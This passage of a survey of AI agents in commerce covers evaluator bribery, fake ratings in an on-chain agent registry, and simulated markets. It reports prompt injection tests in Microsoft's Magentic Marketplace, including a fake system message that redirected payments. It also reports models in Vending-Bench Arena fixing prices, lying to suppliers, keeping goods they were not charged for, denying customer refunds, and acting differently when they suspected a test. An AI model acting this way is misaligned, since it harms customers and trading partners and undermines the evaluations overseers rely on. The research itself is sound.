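An evaluator may also be dishonest. *Security of Autonomous LLM Agents in Agentic Commerce* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways this could happen. A seller could secretly pay or own the evaluator, or an attacker could register many evaluators so that one of them is likely to get the job.

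Crapis and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious evaluator can approve or reject whatever it likes, and recommend reputation or deposits for valuable jobs. Sun and colleagues work out how large a deposit would have to be. Let g be what the cheat gains, t the number of approvals it has to buy and q the chance that a false approval costs an evaluator its deposit. Bribery stops paying when each deposit b satisfies

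b > g / (tq)

A seller that delivers nonsense for the importer's job gains at most $4.00. If one false approval in five leads to a penalty, a single evaluator needs a deposit of more than $20, five times the price of the job, to make accepting a bribe unprofitable. If two evaluators have to approve, each needs more than $10. Without a deposit, a bribe only has to exceed what the evaluator expects to earn in future, which for a new identity may be almost nothing.

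The chance q of proving that an approval was false depends on the job. Anyone can show that a calculation was wrongly approved, but it is much harder to prove that an evaluator lied about the quality of a translation. If q is close to zero, no affordable deposit is enough to deter lying. Deposits can also distort honest judgments, because an evaluator that loses money for wrong approvals but not for wrong rejections has a reason to reject anything doubtful.

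Developers discussing the standard on the Ethereum Magicians forum have proposed using evaluators who post deposits and are assigned partly at random, so that the buyer can't pick a friend. They later reported that a version was running on a test network but didn't yet require a deposit.

### ERC-8004, a public register of agents

A buyer could avoid some of these problems by hiring only sellers and evaluators with good records. OKX keeps its own records. ERC-8004, another draft Ethereum standard, is meant to provide public ones that any marketplace can read. Singh (2026) notes that its authors came from MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase. It defines three registries:

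- The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file that describes its services.
- The reputation registry stores ratings from clients, with an optional link to evidence.
- The validation registry is for independent checks of an agent's work, for example by someone who runs the job again.

An identity in this system is a token that its owner can sell. The ratings are attached to the identity, so a buyer gets them too, even if the buyer runs a different model.

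The first two registries have been on Ethereum since 29 January 2026. The validation registry had no confirmed launch by mid-May, so ratings were the only public evidence of an agent's quality. For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and rating up to 13 May on the Ethereum, Base and BNB Smart Chain blockchains.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
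|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Agents with any rating | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as linked | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing linked reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

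### How many of the agents work

About 12,000 of the 173,473 registered agents, or 7 percent, had a valid file that listed at least one service. The number of useful agents is probably lower, because some of the listed services may go unused or do poor work.

Many of the rest are placeholders. On Ethereum, 53 percent of agents had no file, and people registered nearly half of the agents in batches of up to 182. Xiong and colleagues found usable descriptions for 98,702 agents across the three blockchains, but these contained only 14,530 different texts. Bulk registrations and empty entries aren't necessarily deceptive, since some platforms register identities in bulk and hand them out to users, and it is normal on the internet to reserve a name before building anything.

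Registrations have continued since then. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 386,665 identities and 527,270 ratings on 26 blockchains as of 3 August. BNB Smart Chain had 62 percent of the identities and 2 percent of the ratings, while Base had 10 percent of the identities and 79 percent of the ratings. Jin and colleagues found about 10,000 fewer agents on Base in August than Xiong and colleagues had found in May, possibly because Jin and colleagues took their totals from a public registry service, which may leave some agents out, instead of reading the blockchains themselves.

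### How many of the ratings are real

Xiong and colleagues looked for evidence that reviewers had dealt with the agents they rated. On each blockchain, at most 0.6 percent of ratings came with proof of payment. Because reviewers might have paid without attaching proof, the researchers also checked whether each reviewer on Base had ever sent the kind of USDC transfer that x402 uses. Only 6.2 percent had. Some of the others may have paid by other means or tried a free service, but this would have to be true of nearly all of them for the ratings to come from actual users.

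To find linked reviewers, they traced each reviewer's wallet back to the wallet that first funded it, and flagged reviewers with a common source. This method can wrongly link strangers who withdrew money from the same exchange. But reviewers in the largest groups also behaved alike, moving from agent to agent and leaving the same scores with the same labels. On Base, one reviewer rated the same agent 1,181 times.

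If the flagged reviewers are removed, about 6,000 agents on the three blockchains still have a rating, or 3.5 percent of those registered, and even those ratings may not come from customers. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) records the first 10,000 agents there. In this smaller sample, Sun and colleagues found 980 ratings, 645 of them by a single reviewer.

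Among agents that also had other ratings, the ratings flagged as suspicious raised the typical score by 11 points on Ethereum and lowered it by 9 points on BNB Smart Chain. Xiong and colleagues didn't test whether anyone lost money by relying on the scores.

The scores are also hard to compare. Reviewers use the same field for marks out of 5, marks out of 100, yes-or-no answers and an agent's revenue in dollars, so an average of them has no clear meaning.

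### Why ratings fail when identities are free

Suppose the importer's agent hires only translators whose ratings average at least 90 out of 100. One translation agent has ten honest ratings that average 70. If an agent has n ratings that average m, it can reach an average of τ by adding

k = n(τ − m) / (100 − τ)

perfect ratings. Here that is 10 × 20 / 10, or 20 ratings. ERC-8004 doesn't let owners rate their own agents, but it only checks the address, so the owner can create a second wallet and rate the agent from there. The typical fee for a rating on Base was 0.27 cents, which makes the total 5.4 cents.

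The owner could also abandon the agent's identity and register a new one, which needs only one perfect rating to average 100. This undermines the main reason to do good work, which is to keep getting hired. On the $4.00 job, the seller spends 60 cents on a good translation and keeps $3.40. It saves the 60 cents if it sends nonsense that gets past the evaluator. If it had to keep its name, losing even one later job would cost it far more than it saved. But a new name costs only a few cents, so the seller can cheat on every job and still save money.

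The same weakness lets a seller attack its rivals. The registry's built-in summary is a plain average, and a rating can be almost any number. The most-rated agent that Xiong and colleagues found had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would reduce that average to zero.

ERC-8004's designers knew that unfiltered average ratings were easy to manipulate. They expected buyers to count only ratings from reviewers they trusted, and other companies to build services that rate the reviewers. Those services could fix the problem, but Xiong and colleagues found that they hadn't emerged by May.

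### Would deposits, verified identity or proof of payment help?

A deposit makes new identities more expensive. If every reviewer had to put down $5, the owner in the example would need $100 for 20 fake reviewers instead of 5.4 cents. But the owner gets the $100 back unless someone proves the reviews were fake, so the owner may only lose the use of the money for a while. Deposits work best when fraud is easy to prove. They also keep out honest newcomers with little money, although Miller and Drexler saw bonds as a way to let newcomers in.

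Verified identity limits how many reviewers one person can create. AgentBazaar, a project listed by Chainlink, admits only agents with a real person behind them. It uses World ID, a service that lets people prove they are human without giving their names. One person may have good reasons to run 50 agents, so it makes more sense to limit each person's influence than the number of agents. Xiong and colleagues recommend such a limit. Where no verified identity exists, they would treat wallets funded from the same source as one reviewer, though a careful cheat could avoid this by funding each wallet separately. People can also lend or sell their verified identities, but recruiting 20 people costs much more than creating 20 wallets.

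The third remedy is to accept ratings only from paying customers. This would exclude nearly all the ratings in the table, but a seller can be its own customer. It can post a $4.00 job from a second wallet, approve its own work as evaluator and get the $4.00 back to use for the next fake job. One developer in the *ERC-8183* discussion proposed replacing ratings with facts such as completed escrow payments, but a seller could produce these the same way unless the fake customers also had something to lose.

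A platform fee helps here because the seller doesn't get it back. With a 5 percent fee, each fake $4.00 job costs 20 cents, so 20 of them cost $4.00, much more than the 60 cents saved by cheating once. The seller could respond with 20 fake jobs of 10 cents each, which would cost only 10 cents in fees. To prevent that, the platform has to weight ratings in proportion to the amount paid, which Xiong and colleagues suggest as one option. As with x402, proof of payment is weak evidence of the quality of the work.

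These remedies work better in combination. A platform such as OKX is well placed to combine them because it can charge fees, see both sides of a job and remove sellers. But *Crypto Exchange unveils marketplace where AI agents can hire each other* (Ramesh, 2026) reports that OKX also lets people connect agents without an ordinary OKX account. This may make it easy for removed sellers to return under another name.

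*AgentValve* (2026) instead limits how much money a reputation score can put at risk. The importer's agent could similarly give an unknown translator 10 descriptions first, for 20 cents, and have a German speaker read the translations before it sends the other 190.

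## Test markets run with AI buyers and sellers

Payment records can show that the importer's agent paid $4.00 for a translation, but not whether another seller would have done the same job for $3.00. To judge how well an agent buys or sells, researchers need to know what its principal wanted and what else was on offer. In a test market, they can set both. Microsoft Research built one in which agents choose among hundreds of businesses. Anthropic let agents haggle over its employees' belongings, and the start-up Andon Labs has agents run rival vending machines.

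### Magentic Marketplace: choosing among 300 businesses

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's simulated market. In the larger version, 100 agents shop on behalf of customers and 300 represent businesses, which are Mexican restaurants in one set of tests and contractors in another. The researchers generated the customers, menus and prices, and the money is simulated.

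A customer might want crispy flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent searches a directory of names and descriptions, messages some of the restaurants to ask about prices and seating, receives offers and pays for one. Its instructions are to meet every requirement at the lowest price.

The researchers scored each purchase by a simple formula:

U = V × F − P

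P is the price paid. V is what the order is worth to the customer, which the researchers set at twice the average price of the items. F is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose flautas cost $11 on average, so the order is worth $22. A customer who pays $10 at a restaurant that meets every requirement scores $12, but one who pays $10 at a restaurant without the required live music scores minus $10.

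GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total when the search gave them the three businesses that best matched each request. The commercial models did less well with an ordinary keyword search, but still beat two simple rules: picking at random among businesses with the right menu, and picking the cheapest of them. Both rules ignore features such as live music, so much of the agents' advantage probably came from asking about them.

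### The first offer usually wins

Every model had a strong bias towards the first offer it received. According to Microsoft's blog post *Magentic Marketplace*, GPT-4o took the first offer every time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took it 93.3 percent of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 86.7 percent. The lowest rate that Bansal and colleagues mention is 60 percent, for GPT-4.1 hiring contractors. These rates are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests that each model made only about 15 choices in each setting. A bias this large would show up even in such a small sample.

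Suppose one translator bids $4.00 after one second and another bids $3.00 after three seconds. An agent biased toward the first offer pays $4.00, and the cheaper translator would gain more from a faster server than from cutting its price again. A marketplace could remove the advantage of speed by holding all bids until a deadline and delivering them in one list. The order within the list might not matter much. In a test with three identical businesses, GPT-4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each position about equally often.

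The bias may also explain why agents did worse with more choice. When the researchers raised the number of search results from 3 to 100, the customers' total score fell by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 and 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. They ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so it may do better with more. Most models contacted only a few businesses no matter how many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them and still did worse. Bansal and colleagues suspect that a longer list leads agents to contact more unsuitable businesses, whose offers may arrive first.

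### False claims and hidden instructions

The researchers also tested dishonest business descriptions. Some used old sales tricks, such as an invented Michelin listing, a claim of 50,000 satisfied customers or a warning about food poisoning at other restaurants. Others contained prompt injection, which is text written to make an agent follow a stranger's instructions. One was a fake system message telling agents always to choose a particular restaurant. Another declared an emergency and told agents not to contact the competitors.

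The attacks had almost no effect on Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of them, although the fake emergency had some success against Gemini. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3 4B, did badly, and under prompt injection they often sent every payment to the attacker. The two open models also paid more to businesses with invented awards or customers.

These tests may understate the danger, because the researchers wrote the texts in advance. A real attacker could keep rewriting a description until it worked. The tests may also overstate the danger, because earlier sales didn't affect later ones. A restaurant that lied about its seating didn't lose later customers, though it might in a market with refunds and honest reviews.

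### Project Deal: trading real belongings

In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees, each with a budget of $100, let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports that Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy or sell, at what price, and how their agent should bargain. The agents then posted listings, made offers and closed deals in the company's chat system without checking back with the employees.

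The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met to hand over the goods. One man received a snowboard identical to one he already owned. On a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), participants rated individual deals close to 4, and 46 percent said they would pay for a service like this.

Anthropic ran four copies of the market at the same time, with the same people and goods, but only the trades in one of them went ahead. In that market and one other, everybody's agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most advanced model at the time. In the remaining two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Since the trades in those two markets didn't go ahead, nobody lost money by having the weaker model.

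### How much a stronger model was worth

The same broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. Most differences were smaller. For the 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed market and Haiku sold in the other, Opus got $3.64 more on average. Anthropic estimated from all 782 deals in the four markets that an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less.

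Together, these estimates mean that an item's price shifts by about $5.13, a quarter of the $20.05 average, depending on which side has the stronger model. If both sides have Opus, the effects nearly cancel, and the price is only 23 cents higher than if both had Haiku. Each side therefore has a reason to spend up to about $2.50 per deal on a better model, even though neither gets a much better price if both do.

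A better model may also help people complete more deals. People with Opus completed about two more each than people with Haiku, although some of those may have been deals that Haiku users would otherwise have made. Anthropic acknowledges a weakness in the price estimates. The agents chose their own deals, so Opus may have found better opportunities instead of bargaining harder for the same ones.

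Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference. Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After Anthropic adjusted for the higher asking prices, the remaining difference was small enough to be due to chance.

### Whether people noticed

Participants gave deals made by Opus an average fairness score of 4.05 and deals made by Haiku 4.06. Anthropic then showed participants the results of all four markets without naming the models. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus result higher and 11 ranked their Haiku result higher.

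A split of 17 to 11 could easily happen by chance, so the survey gives no good evidence that people noticed the difference. But 28 people are too few to rule out a modest preference for Opus. People may also have cared more about which items they got than about a few dollars. Outside an experiment, the difference would be harder to see, because the bike's owner would see the $38 but never learn about the $65.

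The participants were volunteers from one company trading with colleagues, and Anthropic didn't try to make the market competitive. One employee told the agent that it was important to seem nice and not like a haggler. Businesses with money at stake would probably give different instructions.

### Vending-Bench Arena: rival vending machines

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* tests how well a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. The model starts with $500, finds suppliers, orders stock by email, sets prices and deals with complaints. It is scored on its final bank balance and instructed to do "whatever it takes" to maximize it.

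In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location. They can email one another, trade goods and send money. TechFeed reports that agents in the July 2026 games knew their rivals were AI models, but human pseudonyms hid which model was which.

Agents have repeatedly used these emails to fix prices. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded its three rivals to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water, according to Claude World. In the five games described in Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 was the only model to propose a price agreement. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did.

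| Games in 2026 | Models | Price agreements |
|---|---|---|
| February | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 | Opus 4.6 proposed one and the others joined |
| June | Fable 5, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Fable 5 proposed them, Opus 4.8 accepted, GPT-5.5 never did |
| July | Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 | Opus 5 proposed or joined them in all six games |
| September | Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 | None |

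The agreements often broke down. Reece (2026), quoting a TechCrunch report on the July games, describes a case in which all three models were buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15, and when the others agreed, it immediately cut its own price to $2.14. Over the July games, Opus 5 broke 11 truces, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

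### Why two sellers would fix prices, and why they would cheat

The prices in that July game show what makes collusion both attractive and fragile. Suppose there are only two sellers, A and B, each paying $1.50 a bottle. Every day 100 people buy one bottle each from whichever machine is cheaper, and they split evenly if the prices are the same. The daily profits are then:

| | B charges $2.15 | B charges $2.14 |
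|---|---|---|
| **A charges $2.15** | $32.50 each | A gets nothing, B gets $64.00 |
| **A charges $2.14** | A gets $64.00, B gets nothing | $32.00 each |

A earns more at $2.14 whatever B charges. B is in the same position, so both cut their prices. They then cut to $2.13 for the same reason, and so on until the price is a cent or two above cost. At $1.51, each seller makes 50 cents a day, and customers pay $64 a day less for 100 bottles than under the agreement.

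This changes if the sellers meet every day. Suppose each charges $2.15 as long as the other does, but drops to $1.51 if the other undercuts. A seller that undercuts makes an extra $31.50 on the first day. From then on it makes 50 cents a day instead of $32.50, which is $32.00 less, so one day at the lower price more than cancels the gain.

Economists state the condition more generally. Let C be the daily profit when both sellers keep the price high, D the profit on the day one of them cheats, and W the profit in a price war that never ends. If δ is the chance that the market continues for another day, keeping the price high pays when

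δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − W)

In this example, that is 31.50 / 63.50, or about 0.5, so the sellers can sustain the high price if there is at least an even chance of another day.

More sellers make cheating more tempting. With four sellers, as in the February games, each makes $16.25 a day at the agreed price, and a cheat gains $47.75 on the first day. About three days of price war then cancel the gain. A known final day also weakens the agreement, because nobody can punish a seller who cheats that day. Arena games have one, since each lasts a year.

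Quick reactions make price cuts less profitable. If B checks A's price once a day, A can profit from a cut for a whole day, but if B's software checks every few minutes, A gains almost nothing before B responds. Two agents that constantly watch each other's prices may therefore find it easier to keep prices high than two shopkeepers would.

### Collusion without a message

The sellers can raise prices together without talking, because each can see the other's price and respond to it. If both are charging $1.51, A can raise its price to $2.15 and wait, which costs it only the 50 cents a day it was making. If B understands and matches the increase, each makes $32.50. If B keeps undercutting instead, A would return to $1.51 and B would lose the chance of a much larger profit.

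The difference matters legally because an agreement between competitors to fix prices is illegal in the United States under the Sherman Act, but charging the same high price without an agreement generally isn't. Investigators who read the agents' emails would find the Arena's agreements, but they would find no agreement in the example above, even though customers would pay just as much.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had language models set prices in simulated markets with a few sellers. The models quickly settled on prices above the competitive level, although nobody had told them to collude. Small, seemingly harmless changes to the wording of their instructions could make a large difference to how high the prices went. The researchers found that concern about starting a price war contributed to the high prices.

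A ban on messages between rival agents would stop the kind of agreement seen in the Arena but might leave prices high. A principal or regulator would also have to compare prices with costs and test how an agent responds when a rival cuts its price.

### Trades between rivals

The Arena's agents also traded with one another, usually when one had stock that another needed. In February, Opus 4.6 sold sweets at a markup to rivals that badly needed stock and directed competitors to expensive suppliers, according to Futurism.

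A sale like this can benefit both sides, because a machine with overpriced sweets still earns more than an empty one. It also gives the supplier power over a competitor. In its written reasoning in June, Fable 5 planned to make a rival a dependent wholesale customer so that it could dictate the rival's prices. TechFeed reports that in July, Opus 5 offered bulk discounts to rivals that followed its retail prices. This gives rivals more reason to comply than an ordinary price agreement does, because a seller that undercut Opus 5 would lose its discount as well as start a price war.

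### False statements

Andon Labs also found agents lying to suppliers. Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it, or its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose.

In one solo game, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda. It told a new supplier that it paid $1.00, a price it had requested from its current supplier but not received. The new supplier matched the false price, so the lie saved Opus 5.5 35 cents a can. In another game, Opus 5.5 took the prices it had paid, reduced them by about a fifth and presented them as its previous distributor's prices.

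Grok 4.7 also invented prices, and it lied to both rivals and suppliers. GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers, and it kept goods that nobody had charged it for.

Such lies work because the supplier can't see what the buyer pays elsewhere. The importer's chain of agents had the same hidden-information problem, but here the buyer holds the information. A supplier could protect itself by ignoring any competing quote it can't verify.

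Customers also lost out. Opus 5 paid $8.54 in refunds over its six Arena games in July, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won, according to TechRepublic. In one game, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund requests would save money and had no clear penalty.

### Do the results hold for newer models?

Developers have since replaced all the models in Microsoft's and Anthropic's experiments. In his talk *Testing societies of agents at scale*, Bansal calls the Magentic results early findings and gives no figures for later models. A current model might wait for a second offer. Project Deal's results may stay relevant longer, because it measured the gap between a strong model and a weak one, and people will probably keep using models of different strengths.

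Andon Labs has tested newer models, with mixed results. Its *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 joined price cartels less than earlier models. The next Anthropic model Andon Labs tested, Fable 5, formed them in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. Opus 5 then took part in price agreements in every Arena game it played. In September, Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, but it still lied to suppliers. GPT models refused price agreements in June but proposed one in July.

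Some models might have read the instruction to do "whatever it takes" as permission to cheat, but that can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 refused to fix prices in the same test. The instruction is also realistic, since plenty of businesses would tell an agent to make as much money as possible. It would still be useful to know how often the same models collude when their instructions forbid it.

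The September result is also limited, because it comes from four games and a model's conduct can depend on its rivals. Opus 4.8 never proposed a price agreement in the five June games, so it would have had a clean record if Fable 5 hadn't invited it. Opus 5.5's repeated refusals are fairly strong evidence about that model, but Grok 4.7's clean record on price-fixing is much weaker evidence if nobody proposed an agreement to it.

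Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test, either better because they think they are being graded or worse because they think nobody will get hurt. In June, Fable 5 wrote in its reasoning that it could leave customers unpaid because they were "part of the simulation anyway". In November, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) described how Fable 5.2 recalled details from the paper about the test while playing the solo version. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that its trading partners were fake. It placed small orders, missed the wholesale discounts and finished twelfth.

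## Bidding and payment inside a team of models

The vending machine agents in the Arena worked for themselves. Agents that have the same owner and work on the same problem can also bid against one another. Most teams of models have a manager, usually another model, that decides which agent does what. In some recent experiments, researchers replaced the manager with an auction. The agents bid for the next turn with money that exists only as a number in the researchers' software, and their earnings determine which of them stay on the team.

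*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind built at Harvard, MIT and other institutions. The teams so far have had 10 to 17 agents, according to *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026), an article for Harvard's Kempner Institute.

### The rules of Economy of Minds

All the agents in a team run the same model and differ only in their prompts. Each has a condition for when it should act, instructions for what to do, a fixed bid and a balance of play money. A task goes like this:

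1. For each agent, the software asks the model whether that agent's condition fits the current state of the work.
2. Among the agents whose condition fits, the one with the highest bid wins the turn.
3. The winner pays its bid to the agent that acted just before it. The first winner has no predecessor, so it pays "the house", and that money leaves the game.
4. The winner acts, for example by writing the next step of a solution. Then the next auction begins.
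5. When the task ends, the last agent to act receives a reward from outside if the result is good.

The winner pays its own bid, unlike in the second-price auction described earlier, but it can't lower that bid to increase its profit.

Each agent also pays rent periodically. The software deletes agents that run out of money and adds new ones. Some are copies of the richest agent with a small change to the prompt, and others are corrected versions of agents that failed. Each new agent starts with some money and a bid slightly above its best rival's, which guarantees it at least one turn.

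### One round with three agents

Suppose a planner, a solver and a checker each have 20 credits, and their bids are 2, 5 and 8. The task is a maths problem with a reward of 10. The planner's condition matches a new problem, the solver's matches a problem with a plan, and the checker's matches a finished solution.

| | Planner | Solver | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Planner pays 2 to the house and writes a plan | 18 | 20 | 20 |
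| Solver pays 5 to the planner and solves the problem | 23 | 15 | 20 |
| Checker pays 8 to the solver and submits the answer | 23 | 23 | 12 |
| The answer is right, and the checker receives 10 | 23 | 23 | 22 |
| Each pays 1 in rent | 22 | 22 | 21 |

The planner made a profit without receiving any of the reward directly, because the solver paid it for a problem that came with a plan. If the plan had been unusable, the solver's condition wouldn't have been met, so the task would have ended and the planner would have lost its 2 credits.

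A plan that looks usable but leads to a wrong answer takes longer to penalize, because the planner and solver still get paid and only the checker loses 8. If bad plans cut the success rate to half, the checker pays 8 for a turn worth 5 on average, and with rent it goes bankrupt after about five tasks. Any replacement has to bid less than 5 to survive. The solver still pays 5 for its own turn, so it now loses money too, and the loss eventually reaches the planner. If good plans raise the success rate to 95 percent, a checker can afford to bid up to 9.50, which leaves more money for the agents before it.

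Qi and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, bids settle close to what a turn is worth. Let V be what the best available agent can expect to earn from a turn, including the next agent's payment, and let ε be the most by which a newcomer outbids its rivals. Agents that bid more than V go bankrupt. If the highest bid is well below V, a newcomer can bid a little more, take over the turns and still make a profit. In the long run, the highest surviving bid b satisfies

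V − ε ≤ b ≤ V

The proof assumes that the same situation recurs, that payoffs stay stable and that good newcomers keep arriving. A team that trains on 30 tasks, as in one of the experiments, has little time to reach the result it proves.

### Holland's bucket brigade and Baum's Hayek machine

The payment rule goes back to the "bucket brigade," which the computer scientist John Holland described in the 1980s. Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber explain in *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds* that Holland's agents were simple rules that responded to one message by sending another. Each rule had a "strength" that served as its money. The highest bidders got to send their messages, and their bids went to the rules that had been active one step earlier. A rule that never received a reward itself could therefore still earn money by leading to one that did.

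Eric Baum developed the idea into the Hayek machine in the 1990s. He named it after Friedrich Hayek, the economist who argued that prices let people use scattered knowledge that no central planner could collect. Baum's *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* uses prices to estimate future reward, choose the next agent to act and keep out newcomers that are worse than their direct competitors.

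Holland's system had never linked rules into long chains that solved interesting problems. In *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, Baum and Durdanovic (2000) blamed this partly on a lack of ownership. Several rules could be active when a reward arrived, and they usually shared it. A rule could therefore profit just by being active at the right moment, even if it made the result worse. They compared this to the tragedy of the commons, in which people ruin a shared resource because each gains by using more of it. In the Hayek machine, one agent at a time buys the whole problem, and only that agent can act on the problem, collect the reward, or sell the problem to the next agent.

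The other failure involved money created from nothing. In Holland's system, the amount one rule paid didn't have to match what others received. When Baum and Durdanovic allowed such mismatches in their own system, the agents learned to exploit any way of creating money instead of solving the problems. Letting money leak out too fast was also harmful, because it left a population of essentially random agents. The conditions they adopted, which they credited to Miller and Drexler's work, were that everything has an owner, trades are voluntary, and whatever one agent pays, another receives.

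Baum and Durdanovic's main test was a puzzle that required copying a stack of coloured blocks by moving one block at a time. The Hayek machine solved almost all random puzzles with stacks 200 blocks high, while competing methods managed stacks of at most 8. When they chose winners at random, with higher bids only improving the odds, the system never got past 6 blocks.

Kwee and colleagues had trouble reproducing this success with a later version, which typically reached five blocks and then stalled. They also started it with five rules from Baum and Durdanovic's system that together could solve the puzzle at any height. It progressed much more slowly once agents could create new agents, probably because the new agents always won their first auctions and interrupted a team that already worked.

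Newcomers have the same advantage in Economy of Minds. The system also gives them their starting money, whereas a parent in the Hayek machine had to pay for its child. This creates new money, which a useless agent can live on until rent uses it up.

### Results against a single model and an unpaid team

In the best-known result, a team running the small model Llama 3.1 8B solved 15.9 percent of a set of competition maths problems before training and 57.0 percent in its best run after training. A single agent using the same model solved 51.9 percent.

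| Correct answers | Team, average | Team, best run | Single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 43.9% | 57.0% | 51.9% |
| Financial research | 52.5% | 65.0% | 45.0% |
| Scientific research | 8.5% | 20.0% | 1.8% on average, 5.0% at best |

The average team did worse at maths than the single agent, whose score Qi and colleagues took from published figures. The team was at a disadvantage because each member could write only about 128 tokens per turn.

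The financial test had only 20 questions, so the team's average lead over the single agent was one or two questions. In a separate comparison, the team scored 60 percent and an unpaid team that debated the answers scored 50 percent, a difference of two questions.

Qi and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. Without the auction, the average on the financial questions fell from 52.5 to 48.0 percent, a drop of less than one question. It fell to 33.5 percent without copies of successful agents, and to 26.0 percent without new agents based on failed ones. Most of the improvement seems to have come from rewriting prompts between tasks. Choosing turns by auction added little, though payment can still help by showing which prompts to copy.

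The paid team did better against an unpaid team when the task was to write a program that moves data cheaply between cloud regions. Its average cost over three attempts was 673, compared with 999 for an unpaid team that had as many tries as the paid team had training rounds. However, the unpaid team didn't improve its agents between tries, so it's unclear from this comparison whether the paid team won because of payment or because it kept learning. On a chip design task, the paid team beat a single agent using the same model by about 9 percent on a measure that combines energy use and time.

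None of these comparisons gave both sides the same computing budget. The team's rules require every agent to make one model call per step to check the conditions, so 15 agents make 45 checks over three steps, in addition to the three actions. John reports that the researchers plan to compare, at equal budgets, a larger team, a stronger model and a single model given more computing time.

Payments also stop after training, though the frozen bids still decide which agent acts during the tests. The balances work like the scores that developers use to train a model, except that they are used to select prompts instead of adjusting the model's internal numbers.

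### Agents that choose their own bids

Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*, object that the agents in Economy of Minds aren't really economic actors, because they don't try to increase their earnings. These researchers, mostly at Google DeepMind, gave each agent in their own system a small neural network that learns how much to bid. A turn is worth what the next agent is expected to pay, minus the cost of doing the work. If the next agent will pay 8 and the work costs 1, the turn is worth 7. An agent that wins with a bid of 7 gains nothing, while one that wins with a bid of 5 gains 2.

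Bidding works only if several agents want the same turn. In one simulation, translating French directly into English cost 50 cents, but going through Spanish cost 2 cents. When only one agent could do each step, it learned to bid almost nothing. The agent before it then couldn't cover its costs and dropped out, and the failure spread back through the earlier steps until the market collapsed. With two agents per step, two of the four learning methods kept the market going, and with four agents per step, all the methods did.

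Too much competition is also a problem. In *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Chang and colleagues entered exact copies of each agent in second-price auctions so that the full value of the work would pass back along the chain. But competition between exact copies leaves no profit, so their owners would have no reason to enter them.

A good auction rule may also have little effect if bidders don't adjust their bids to it. In the experiments for *Engineering Simplicity* (2026), GPT-4o bid 82 to 88 percent of what an item was worth to it, whether the winner paid the highest, second-highest or third-highest bid. Its best strategy in the second-price auction was to bid the full value.

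Gemp and colleagues got their best result on questions that required searching several collections of documents. The market answered 73.4 percent correctly and cost about three times as much as a single agent with the same model, which answered 48.4 percent correctly. A stronger model working alone reached 78.8 percent but cost about ten times as much as the market. The market's accuracy depended heavily on the learning method and fell to 40 percent with a different one.

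On a different set of questions, the market and the single agent scored almost the same, at 85.0 and 84.8 percent, but the market cost eight times as much. Nearly all of its cost came from a central model that rated each agent's suitability before the bidding, so the market still had the expense of a manager even though no manager made the decisions.

### Do prices coordinate better than a manager?

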